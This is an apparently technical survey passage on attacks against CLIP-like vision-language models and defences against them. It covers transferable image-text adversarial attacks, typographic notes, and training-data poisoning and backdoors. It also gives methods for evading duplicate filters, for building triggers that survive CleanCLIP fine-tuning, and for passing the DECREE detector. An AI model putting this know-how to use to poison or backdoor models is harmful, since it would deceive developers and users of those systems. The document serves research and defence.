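The image attack has almost no effect when transferred to TCL, even though TCL has the same architecture as ALBEF, while the word replacements remain just as effective. Co-Attack beats the independent attacks on ALBEF but does worse than them on the other two models. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and found that the two methods transferred equally well, both reaching about 18.6% on TCL. Coordination may therefore not harm transfer, but Co-Attack's form of it was not found to help much in either comparison when attacks were transferred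 from ALBEF.

Lu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the captions that an attack doesn't use. Each Flickr30K photograph has five captions, and Co-Attack pushes the image away from only one at a time. They took altered images that no longer matched any of their captions in ALBEF and tested them on TCL. There, 50.5% of the images from Co-Attack and 46.8% of those from independent attacks matched a caption that the attack had not used. Lu and colleagues describe this as half of the failed transfers, but the percentages are shares of all the images that had deceived ALBEF. For CLIP, the shares were 41% to 43%.

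Their Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) uses all the captions together. It first replaces one word in each caption so as to lower the caption's cosine with the original image. It then alters the image to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{s}\cos\big(f(r_s(I')),\,g(T'_i)\big)$$

where M is the number of captions, T′ with index i is an altered caption, and r_s resizes the image to scale s. There are five scales, from half to one and a half times the original size, so an image with five captions contributes 25 cosines. As with the hub attack, the sum over captions depends only on the centre of their embeddings. SGA pushes the image away from that centre, whereas the hub attack pulls it in. The resizing discourages pixel patterns that work at only one resolution and may exploit a peculiarity of ALBEF. In a last step, SGA returns to the original caption and chooses its replacement word again, this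 time to lower the match with the altered image.

SGA's large improvement over Co-Attack came in transfer between two closely related models, ALBEF and TCL. Its success rate on TCL was 45.4% for caption retrieval, compared with 15.2% for Co-Attack, and 55.3% for image retrieval, compared with 29.5%. With SGA, only 28.9% of the images that had fooled ALBEF matched another of their captions in TCL. The gain was much smaller on CLIP, where SGA's 33.4% for caption retrieval was only four percentage points above word replacement alone. For image retrieval on CLIP, SGA (44.2%) did slightly worse than the independent attacks (45.2%).

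BLIP is closer in design to ALBEF than to CLIP, and attacks computed on ALBEF transfer to it more easily. Ren and colleagues found that SGA succeeded on 36.1% of BLIP's caption searches when computed on ALBEF, but on only 13.6% when computed on CLIP with a ResNet encoder. Lu and colleagues had BLIP write captions for images altered using ALBEF. Its score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, fell modestly, from 133.3 to 125.5 with Co-Attack and to 116.0 with SGA.

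### SGA's successors

Many later attacks build on SGA. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine attacks, again at 2/255 with one replaced word. When attacks made on ALBEF were tested on TCL, SGA's success rate for caption retrieval was 46.0%, compared with 50.8% for DRA (2024) and 57.1% for SA-AET (2025). DRA and SA-AET guide the search with intermediate versions of the altered image as well as the original, so the result depends less on the path the search took. Three attacks from 2026 had higher rates, with 63.7% for SimVLA, 73.0% for HQA-VLAttack and 74.7% for RAO, which Shen and colleagues developed.

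Ren and colleagues built SimVLA by removing SGA's last step and changing how it chooses words. That step lowers the match between image and text on the attacker's own model but makes the attack transfer less well. Without it, SGA's success from ALBEF to CLIP rose from 32.4% to 35.7%, apparently because the step had fitted the words too closely to ALBEF. SimVLA also uses the image to decide which word to replace, whereas the earlier attacks used only the sentence. This change contributed more to SimVLA's success than removing the step did. Before altering the image, SimVLA drops the word least related to it, such as "owner" in a caption about a dog and a ball when no owner is visible.

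Lu and colleagues found that the order of the steps made little difference to SGA. Ren and colleagues found that for SimVLA, the effect of the order depends on the target model. Changing the text first gave 52.5% on CLIP, compared with 41.6% for changing the image first. On TCL, the two orders gave almost equal results, at 63.7% and 62.4%.

RAO searches more widely for changes to both the image and the text. For the image, it uses the current gradient, as PGD does, but also keeps gradients from earlier rounds, mixes them at random into ten candidate directions, and discards those that do not help. It then adds up the updates computed at the remaining points. For the text, it tries substitutes for every word instead of picking one important word in advance, and compares each altered caption with five crops of the image as well as the whole. These changes also helped attacks transfer between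 less similar models. When attacks were built on ALBEF and tested on CLIP with a vision transformer, RAO succeeded on 62.3% of caption searches, nearly twice SGA's 33.4%. When they were built on CLIP and tested on ALBEF, RAO succeeded on only 32.0%, so CLIP's public weights are less useful for attacking ALBEF than ALBEF's are for attacking CLIP.

Papers on other attacks report similar progress, but their figures are hard to compare. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) introduced LSSA, which beat SGA by 14.75 percentage points in caption retrieval when transferred from ALBEF to TCL. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports 95.2% for its DeBias-Attack on the same pair of models, using COCO. It also reports 88.5% for the older DRA, whereas Ren and colleagues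 measured 60.0% for DRA on COCO. The settings must differ in some important way, so only comparisons within one test are safe.

### How much of the gain comes from the words?

In tests by Lu and colleagues, word replacements succeeded on 27% to 30% of CLIP's caption searches, whichever of the four models was used to compute them, including CLIP itself. On ALBEF, the range was 9% to 12%. An attacker therefore gains almost nothing by computing the replacements on the target model. The models may share a weakness to the same harmless substitutions, but they would also react alike if the new word made the caption wrong.

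Ren and colleagues varied the image and text budgets separately and found that replacing more words has a large effect. They computed SimVLA attacks on ALBEF and tested them on CLIP. With one word replaced, increasing the image budget from 2/255 to 16/255 raised the success rate from 52.5% to 72.2%. Replacing a second word instead, with the image budget still at 2/255, raised it to 69.3%. Three words gave 83.9% and five gave 93.9%. Many captions are about a dozen words long, however, so five replacements can turn one into a description of something else.

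Replacing even one word can make a caption false, because these attacks limit how many words change but put little or no limit on what the new words mean. Ren and colleagues state that earlier work did not restrict the meaning of the substitutes. SimVLA may make false captions more likely. It uses the picture to find the most influential word, so it tends to select words for things the picture shows, and replacing one of those can easily make the caption false. Using the picture this way accounts for much of SimVLA's advantage on CLIP, where success fell from 52.5% to 41.6% without it. Restoring SGA's last step lowered success only to 45.8%. The original words and their substitutes had an average similarity of 0.95, but antonyms often score highly on such measures too, so this is weak evidence that the meaning was preserved. RAO draws most of its substitutes from word vectors that researchers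 adjusted to bring synonyms together, which should help, but it accepts any word with a cosine similarity above 0.4.

The same doubt affects a test on commercial systems. Ren and colleagues gave the altered pairs to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and asked whether the text matched the image. GPT-5.4 answered "mismatch" for 56.4% of SimVLA's pairs and GPT-5.5 for 45.2%. They counted every such answer as a successful attack, even though "mismatch" was the right answer where the new word had made the caption false. They also gave no figure for unaltered pairs. GPT-5.5 answered "mismatch" for 41.0% of SGA's pairs but only 19.2% of SA-AET's, although SA-AET transfers better to both TCL and CLIP. This reversal would make sense if SGA's substitutes made captions false more often, but would be odd if the test measured how well an attack deceives a model.

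In a fairer test, people would read each altered caption beside the original picture, and only captions that still fit would count. Until someone runs this test on the attacks above, their success rates are best read as upper limits on how often they deceive a model. The image-only rates do not have this problem, because a change of 2/255 does not alter what a picture shows.

### Who controls both inputs?

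Most uses of CLIP let an attacker control only one of the two inputs. In zero-shot classification, the operator writes the category sentences and the attacker submits a picture. In a picture search, the customer types the query and the attacker can alter only images in the collection. The joint retrieval tests give the attacker more access, since they alter both the query and the items it should find.

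An attacker who can change only one input succeeds much less often. When Shen and colleagues computed RAO attacks on CLIP and used them on TCL, they succeeded on 33.8% of caption searches with both inputs altered, 20.1% with only the text altered and 13.9% with only the image altered. An attacker who can only submit pictures to a model they can't inspect should expect a rate of around 13.9% if the two models differ as much as CLIP and TCL do. Without RAO's extra search directions and varied copies of the image, the image-only attack succeeded on just 5.3%.

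Someone who posts a picture with a description, such as a marketplace seller, controls both. But Co-Attack and SGA lower the match between a picture and its own caption, and a seller who wanted that could write an unrelated description. Sellers usually want their listings to match buyers' queries, which they do not control. To rise in the rankings, they would need an attack that raises the match score, like the hub attack.

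Joint attacks make more sense against a system that classifies a picture and its caption together. A social network might use such a system to detect posts in which an innocent picture and an innocent sentence combine into an insult. The person posting controls both and wants to evade detection. Visual entailment is the closest of these tests to that situation, because a fused model assigns one label to the pair. On that test, Co-Attack improved on the best image-only attack by only two percentage points for ALBEF and four for TCL, although Zhang and colleagues had full access to both models.

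An attacker with many posts may also find it impractical to compute a new image change for each one. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines word replacements with a single pixel pattern that the attacker can add to any picture. However, a pattern that disrupts retrieval may not disrupt captioning.

Altered text is also easier to spot than altered pixels, as Shen and colleagues concede, but how much this matters depends on the reader. An editor comparing a caption with an earlier version would notice a replaced word at once. A buyer who sees only the new description would miss it unless the word sounded odd or contradicted the picture.

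## Why can words written in a picture mislead CLIP?

In a typographic attack, the attacker puts misleading text in the picture, for example by sticking a note on an object. CLIP then often matches the photograph to the written word instead of the object. The attacker needs no gradients or access to the model.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described the attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, after finding neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One neuron responds strongly to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider", so writing the word can have much the same effect as showing the animal.

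Goh and colleagues measured the attack by printing a word at eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and classifying the results with a final layer trained on CLIP's features. The word "trash" caused 95.4% of the pictures to be classified as "waste container", although the letters changed only 7.6% of the pixels. "Shark" produced "great white shark" in 62.2% of cases. Text that did not name the category also worked, with "meow" producing "Siamese cat" in 46.5% of cases and "$$$" producing "piggy bank" in 36.4%. The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so a word picked at random would probably do worse.

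In zero-shot classification, the attacker can skip much of that search by using a word from the operator's sentence. To pass off a dog as a cat, for example, the attacker can write "cat" on the picture. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) extended the search to text that does not match the target category and to graphics without text, and found that both can mislead these models. Some of these additions kept up to 90% of their effect on a different model.

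### How captions teach CLIP to read

CLIP's contrastive loss rewards any feature that picks out an image's own caption from the others in the batch. If the image is a book cover and the caption gives the title, CLIP can match them by reading the title. A classifier with a fixed list of categories gains much less from reading, because few of its training pictures have their category written on them.

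Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion pictures from LAION-2B, a public dataset used to train OpenCLIP models. They found text in 54.6% of the pictures. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the picture, or 30% if near-matches count. In a small sample described in *T-MARS* (2023), 20.7% of pictures had nothing in common with their captions except the text. OpenAI trained CLIP on a different dataset, so this is indirect evidence about CLIP itself.

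Lin and colleagues also tested OpenAI's CLIP directly. Pictures containing text had an average cosine similarity of 0.336 with their captions. Painting over the text lowered the average to 0.297, while painting over areas where other pictures had text lowered it only to 0.326. The difference between these two results, 0.029, is about as large as the margin between dog and cat in the earlier example.

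CLIP's bias towards written text can pass to models trained on data it has filtered. The creators of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-text pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28, which favours pictures that have their captions written on them. When Lin and colleagues trained new models on pairs whose captions appeared in the picture, the models learned to recognise text in images but lost most of their zero-shot ability on other tasks.

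### How often a handwritten note succeeds

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest measurement. Nine people photographed everyday objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, producing 1,162 pictures with 660 different objects and 206 words. Each picture has three versions: the original, a copy with the note blanked out, and a copy with the same word added digitally in a standard font. The model chooses between two labels, the object and the written word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

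Across 99 models, handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and digital text lowered it by 36. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Training data | Blank note | Handwritten | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
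| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

The two OpenAI models chose the word more often than the object. Offering only two labels makes it clear which one a model favours, but it also guarantees that the attacker's word is one of the options. A classifier without a "taxi" category cannot output "taxi", though the note may still push it towards a related category.

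Accuracy on the handwritten notes varied widely with training data, from 68.4% to 91.8% among ViT-B/16 models trained on different datasets. With one web collection, accuracy was 88.7% when the data was unfiltered but 71.2% after filtering with OpenAI's CLIP, which is consistent with filtering passing on CLIP's preference for text. The amount of data may matter too. Accuracy was 80.1% with the large version of the DataComp dataset and 68.4% with the extra-large version, possibly because a model that has learned more reads better.

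Larger models were not consistently safer. Models that divide the image into smaller patches tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they can read smaller writing, but the comparison includes few models. Larger notes also misled the models more.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital text is a good substitute for handwriting. Their figures suggest, however, that digital tests identify the vulnerable pictures well but overstate how often a handwritten note would work. For an average model with over 90% accuracy on the blank notes, handwriting succeeded on 359 pictures. Digital text succeeded on 341 of those, and on another 154 where handwriting failed.

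### Why a pixel budget does not describe the attack

The effect of written words on CLIP depends on what they spell, and no distance between pixel values measures that. Black ink on white paper can change a colour value by more than 200 steps, far beyond the 2 steps that a budget of 2/255 allows, while leaving most of the picture unchanged. Counting the changed pixels doesn't measure the effect either, because eight meaningless scribbles could change as many pixels as eight copies of "trash".

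Someone can put a written note on a real object and photograph it without altering an image file. There is then no original image from which to measure a distance, so adversarial training against pixel changes of limited size offers no guarantee against such pictures.

The budget also ensured that the correct answer stayed the same. When an attack uses written words, a person has to judge whether the answer has changed. A clock beside a note saying "taxi" is still a clock, but the label on a jar may be the only evidence of what the jar contains.

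### A learned word before the class name

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, leave both encoders unchanged and learn one artificial word, DP, to put before each class name. The sentence "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a DP dog". Training adjusts only the vector that represents this word, by minimising

$$-\log p_{\text{DP}}(y\mid \bar{x})+\lambda\,D\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{DP}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

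Here x is a picture with correct label y, and x̄ is the same picture with a wrong class name printed on it. CLIP's class probabilities are p with the ordinary sentences and p_DP with the prefixed ones. The first term rewards correct answers on attacked pictures. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D to keep answers on unaltered pictures close to CLIP's original answers, and λ is 3. Leaving out the second term lowered average accuracy with the prefix on unaltered pictures from 60.9% to 55.4%.

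Writing on the object moves the image embedding by Δr, which changes the cat sentence's lead by (t_cat − t_dog)·Δr. The prefix cannot affect Δr. To reduce the change in the lead, it can only alter the text embeddings so that their difference, t_cat − t_dog, lies less along Δr.

Azuma and Matsui compared the prefix with two earlier defences that do change how CLIP encodes images. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022), by Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, studies whether written words can be separated from visual concepts in CLIP's embeddings. Its defence passes the embeddings through an extra learned layer. PAINT (2022) trains the image encoder on attacked pictures, then averages the new weights with the old ones. All the results are for CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder.

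| Defence | Unaltered (10 datasets) | Digital text (10 datasets) | Photographed notes (3 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Extra layer | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

The prefix lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by an average of 0.6 points, with larger losses in some cases, such as 3.9 points on textures. It recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to digital text. A search system that adopts the prefix can keep using its stored image embeddings. Azuma and Matsui also used the same prefix, without further training, in an object detector built on CLIP. When the detector was given the objects' correct outlines, the prefix raised its score on attacked COCO pictures from 25.0 to 41.0, compared with 65.5 on unaltered pictures.

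*QuISE* (2026) points out that the prefix must come before a class name, so it doesn't suit systems that answer open-ended questions. Azuma and Matsui did not measure how the prefix affects CLIP's ability to read text in images. Since the image encoder is unchanged, an operator can restore CLIP's original reading ability by leaving the prefix out.

### Switching off the heads that carry text

A vision transformer summarises the image in a "class token", a vector that later becomes the image embedding. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from the image patches into this token. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) trained simple classifiers to identify the object and the written word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network.

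To find the heads responsible, they then added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated what share of the class token's attention to patches fell on the text in each head. Starting with the head with the highest share, Dyslexify switches off one head at a time and keeps it off if accuracy on attacked pictures improves. It stops when accuracy on unaltered pictures has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement. A switched-off head no longer writes to the class token, but the rest of its output remains. The method selected 8 of 144 heads in a ViT-B encoder, and at most about a tenth of the heads in any of the five models tested.

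On ImageNet-100 pictures with digital text, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points, depending on the model. For ViT-B, it rose from 46.9% to 66.8%, recovering about three quarters of the loss from 74.4% on unaltered pictures. On photographed notes, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures usually changed by less than one point, and the largest loss was 1.7 points, on aircraft.

Reading suffered much more. Hufe and colleagues asked the models to pick the word shown in a picture from a list. With the shorter lists, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and the largest model's from 74.8% to 54.5%. Across all models and list lengths, accuracy fell by between 8 and 30 points. The largest model still recognised over half the words, which also suggests that heads outside the selected group carry information about text.

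*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared these defences on the same five OpenCLIP models. Its own method uses no labelled pictures and looks for heads that respond to pictures with little in common except text. The same group's earlier paper, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), searches for such heads by testing random directions in each head's output. The table shows average accuracy, and its last three columns cover sets of photographed notes.

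| Defence | Unaltered ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| New method, always on | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| New method, only when triggered | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

Neither older method is better on every test set. The Disentangling set has 180 pictures and the PAINT set has 110, so small differences on them mean little. Hufe and colleagues report higher figures for Dyslexify than those in the table (68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2%), which would put it ahead of the new method on PAINT.

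A simpler defence did better than Dyslexify in one important test. Hufe and colleagues used standard software to find and blur the text in digitally attacked ImageNet-100 pictures. All five models were between 2 and 11 points more accurate than with Dyslexify, and accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed. But blurring adds work for every picture, and the researchers reported results only for digital text, which may be easier to detect than handwriting.

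Hufe and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, arguing that it was not feasible because gradients cannot optimise a typographic attack directly. But an attacker can try different words, fonts, sizes and positions and keep whatever works, much as BERT-Attack tries different words. Until someone runs such a search against these defences, we only know how well they resist ordinary notes, not attackers who know about the defence.

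### The conflict between reading and resisting

CLIP needs to read to find a poster by its title or to tell apart two bottles of the same shape, but this ability also lets a note in the picture change its answer. Tests on ordinary object pictures largely miss this conflict, because recognising a dog or an aircraft rarely requires reading. Dyslexify lowers accuracy on ImageNet-100 by less than one point, but we can infer little from this about how much it would harm searches for book covers.

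For some uses, that drawback is acceptable. Hufe and colleagues added misleading text to pictures of skin lesions and gave them to a CLIP-based medical model. On one dataset, its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 62.1%. Dyslexify raised it to 81.4% and did not reduce accuracy on the unaltered pictures, which can be classified without reading text.

The triggered version of Liu and colleagues' method suppresses an attention head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free pictures. This protects accuracy on pictures without text, but a useful product label can trigger the suppression just as a misleading note can. Liu and colleagues also count lower accuracy at recognising the written word as a success, which makes sense for a misleading note but not when the word is useful, as on a medicine bottle's label.

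*QuISE* tries to determine, case by case, whether text in a picture has caused a wrong answer in systems that answer questions about pictures. It finds the text that influences an answer, replaces it with unrelated words, and changes the answer only if two edited versions of the picture give the same alternative. This doesn't require access to the model's weights, but the system has to process several versions of the same picture.

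## What can an attacker do by planting image-text pairs in the training data?

An attacker who plants false image-text pairs in CLIP's training data can make the trained model misidentify one chosen picture, or any picture that carries a chosen mark. Unlike attacks on a finished model, this poisoning lets the attacker control part of what the model learns. A few hundred false pairs among millions can be enough.

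### Why web-scraped pairs are easy to poison

To poison a web-scraped dataset, an attacker only has to post a picture with a caption where a crawler will find it. The attacker chooses both the picture and the caption, and nobody checks that they match, whereas a picture planted in a labelled dataset such as ImageNet has to get past the people who check the labels. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, note that automated cleaning removes duplicates and obvious noise, but its designers did not intend it as a security measure. A little random noise in the picture, or a few extra words in the caption, gets a planted pair past a duplicate filter without weakening the attack.

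In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one picture x* and pairs it with many captions c from a set C that describes something else:

$$P=\{(x^*,c)\;:\;c\in C\}$$

If the chosen label is "basketball", C can simply be captions from the dataset that contain that word. After training, CLIP should classify this one picture as a basketball and behave normally otherwise. A backdoor uses many different pictures x with index i, and pastes the same trigger b, such as a small chequered patch, onto each:

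$$P=\{(x_i\oplus b,\,c)\;:\;c\in C\}$$

These pictures have nothing in common except the patch, so CLIP learns to match the patch with basketball captions. The attacker can later add the patch to any picture.

The attacker needs to vary the captions. CLIP can fit a false pair by moving either embedding towards the other, but only moving the picture's embedding helps the attacker. If one picture appears with dozens of different captions, moving its embedding is the easier way to fit them all.

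### How few pairs are enough

Carlini and Terzis trained an open-source version of CLIP on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of three million captioned web pictures, and on a set of 15 million pairs. For targeted poisoning, they chose a random picture and a random ImageNet label, and measured success across 32 trained models. Planting three pairs among the three million (0.0001%) gave CLIP a 40% chance of choosing the attacker's label from 1,000 possible labels. For backdoors, they used a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the picture.

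Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, repeated the backdoor attack on Conceptual Captions with "banana" as the target.

| Test | Planted pairs | Dataset | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, Carlini and Terzis | 3 | 3 million | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Targeted, Carlini and Terzis | 15 | 15 million | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Backdoor, Carlini and Terzis | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 50% |
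| Backdoor, Bansal and colleagues | 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | 95.3% |
| Backdoor, Bansal and colleagues | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 98.1% |
| Backdoor, Bansal and colleagues | 1,500 | 3 million | 0.05% | 99.9% |

The two groups' results for 300 pairs differ widely, perhaps partly because Bansal and colleagues trained for 64 passes through the data instead of 30 and always used the same target.

At the same shares, an attacker targeting OpenAI's dataset of 400 million pairs would need to plant 400 pairs for targeted poisoning and 40,000 for a backdoor. The true numbers could be lower. When Carlini and Terzis planted 300 pairs in datasets of 50,000 to three million pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong in all of them. With 75 planted pairs, it weakened once the dataset passed a million. The number of planted pairs may therefore matter more than their share, but nobody knows whether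 this holds at 400 million. Larger models were also easier to backdoor, as a model with one million parameters never learned the trigger and one with 30 million always did.

Carlini and Terzis compare their poisoning rate of 0.01% with about 1% for earlier backdoor attacks on classifiers. That comparison overstates the role of contrastive training, because the earlier attackers had to leave the labels correct, while an attacker of CLIP writes the caption. Carlini and Terzis also point out that CLIP is in one respect harder to poison than a classifier. Mislabelling a classifier's training picture sets its answer directly, but an attacker of CLIP can only move an embedding and hope it ends up near the sentence a user later writes. CLIP's vulnerability to poisoning is probably due more to its unchecked training data than to its contrastive loss.

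### Keeping CLIP from learning the planted pairs

Defences for classifiers often look for training examples that the model learns unusually fast, since a trigger is simpler than a real object. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) finds such examples and then makes the model unlearn them. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) suggests that this may work poorly in contrastive training. There, the model learns real content and the trigger from the same planted examples, so the loss on those examples falls about as fast as the loss on ordinary ones.

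Bansal and colleagues adapted the defence Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) to CLIP. It identified 65% of 1,500 planted pairs with a visible patch, but the backdoor still worked 99.9% of the time. In a "label-consistent" attack, which puts the trigger only on pictures whose captions already mention bananas, ABL found three of the 1,500 pairs. This attack succeeded 83.6% of the time. BLIP's caption filter would probably let these pairs through too, because their captions are true.

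Other defences change the training itself. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman introduced RoCLIP in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023). RoCLIP keeps a changing pool of random captions and, in every third pass through the data, pairs each picture with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A picture of a deer that the attacker captioned as a truck then rarely gets a truck caption, because its embedding is not yet near those of truck captions.

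With one million training pairs, RoCLIP reduced successful targeted attacks from 15 of 16 to 2 of 16, and backdoor success from 78% to 0%. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%. RoCLIP also crops and recolours pictures at random, and in a smaller test these changes alone cut backdoor success from 42.3% to 0.3%. The trigger was always in the top left corner, where a crop can remove it, so the result may not hold for triggers placed elsewhere.

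RoCLIP trains on the original captions in the other two passes, on the assumption that an attack needs consistent exposure. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, argue instead that a single pass over the planted pairs can be enough. Their later method, SafeCLIP, tries to keep these pairs out of the contrastive loss from the start:

1. For five passes, SafeCLIP trains the two encoders separately, so that similar pictures move together and similar captions move together. False pairs do no harm here because no picture meets its caption.
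2. It applies CLIP's loss once to all pairs, with a hundredth of the usual learning rate.
3. It divides the pairs by cosine similarity. Those with high scores form a "safe" set and train with CLIP's loss. The rest continue to train the encoders separately.
4. It gradually enlarges the safe set as training goes on.

A planted deer image should by then be close to other deer images and far from its truck caption, so it should fall outside the safe set. SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0% and that of backdoors from up to 100% to 0%, without harming accuracy. Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the training method but can plant at most 0.05% of the pairs for targeted poisoning and 0.15% for a backdoor.

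Such an attacker could choose pictures that already resemble the target category, so the false pairs look plausible. Yang and colleagues tried this against RoCLIP with categories such as dogs and cats, and report that the defence still worked. The test was small, with 15 planted pairs.

In *Semantic Shield*, Ishmam and Thomas use a language model to list the visible features of what each caption describes, such as paws and fur for a dog. Training then ties image patches to these features, penalises attention to patches that match none of them, and gives less weight to pairs that match poorly overall. If an attacker pairs a picture of a dog with a caption about a boat, the listed features might be sails and a propeller, which the picture lacks.

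Ishmam and Thomas tested image-text retrieval, whereas most other defence papers report classification. Without a defence, the model ranked a caption about the attacker's target first for 90.7% of COCO pictures with a patch. Semantic Shield lowered this to 0.9%, and CleanCLIP to 5.4%. Semantic Shield also helped when the attacker mislabelled a whole category, such as by pairing dogs with boat captions. After training on those pairs, the undefended model ranked a wrong match in the top ten for 82% of queries, and the defended model did so for 2.5%. Ishmam and Thomas expect weaker protection for charts and abstract text, which have few nameable parts, and they note that an attacker could also use the caption to mislead the language model.

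These defences have only been tried at small scale. Even the three million pairs of Conceptual Captions are less than 1% of what OpenAI used to train CLIP, and the CLIP model that Bansal and colleagues trained on them reached only about 19% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

### Repairing a poisoned model

Most users download a model and cannot change how its developers trained it. They can fine-tune it on clean pairs, but doing so with CLIP's usual loss does little to remove a backdoor. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, a patch backdoor still worked 99.8% of the time after such fine-tuning, because pairs without the trigger barely change how CLIP responds to it.

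CleanCLIP adds a second loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$$

The self-supervised term, L_self, matches each picture with an altered copy of itself and each caption with a reworded copy. Because it never compares pictures with captions, it trains the image encoder to represent a picture's content independently of the words the attacker tied to the trigger. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1 by default.

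With 100,000 clean pairs, CleanCLIP reduced the patch backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to 10.5%, and zero-shot accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Using only the self-supervised loss, L_self, reduced the success rate to 0.9% but lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 13.1%, because CLIP began to lose its ability to match pictures with captions. The amount of clean data matters most for visible patches. With 10,000 pairs, the patch still worked 53% of the time, while WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the whole picture, almost never worked.

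CleanCLIP also brought the embeddings of images with and without the trigger closer together. When the trigger was a faint overlay, a picture and its triggered copy had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 in the poisoned model, compared with 0.80 in a clean model. CleanCLIP raised it to about 0.72.

Bansal and colleagues also planted a backdoor in OpenAI's released CLIP by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. Using 250,000 clean pairs, CleanCLIP lowered the backdoor's success rate from 94.6% to 17%. Training the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures removed four kinds of backdoor almost completely, but it turns the encoder into part of a classifier with a fixed list of categories.

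### Triggers built to survive the repair

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP*, designed a backdoor to withstand this kind of fine-tuning. CLIP does not associate an ordinary patch with bananas, so training has to create a new link between them, which fine-tuning can weaken. BadCLIP first adjusts the patch so that a clean CLIP already places pictures containing it near bananas. Fine-tuning on real bananas then conflicts little with the backdoor.

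To find the patch, the attacker minimises

$$L=L_t+\lambda_1\max\big(0,\;L_p+\lambda_2L_n+\eta\big)$$

L_t is small when patched pictures match banana captions. L_p is the distance between the patched pictures and real banana pictures, and L_n is the negative of the distance between the patched pictures and their unaltered originals. With λ₂ = 1, the second part is zero once the patched pictures are closer to the real banana pictures than to their originals by a margin η. The weight λ₁ balances the two parts.

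The attacker then fine-tunes OpenAI's CLIP on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500, or 0.3%, carry the patch. This backdoor succeeded in 98.8% of cases without a defence, 92.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 89.6% after CleanCLIP. For a plain patch, the figures were 96.3%, 64.5% and 17.1%. Both goals contributed, since after CleanCLIP a patch optimised only for the captions succeeded in 74.5% of cases and one optimised only for the pictures in 65.2%. Part of this persistence may not depend on poisoning. Liang and colleagues describe the ideal patch as one that misleads the clean model without any change to its weights, so undoing the effects of poisoning would not stop such a patch.

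BadCLIP also evades DECREE, a detector that reconstructs the smallest trigger it can find in an encoder and flags the model if that trigger is unusually small. A DECREE score below 0.1 suggests a backdoor. The score was 0.167 for a clean model, at most 0.054 for four other attacks, and 0.136 for BadCLIP.

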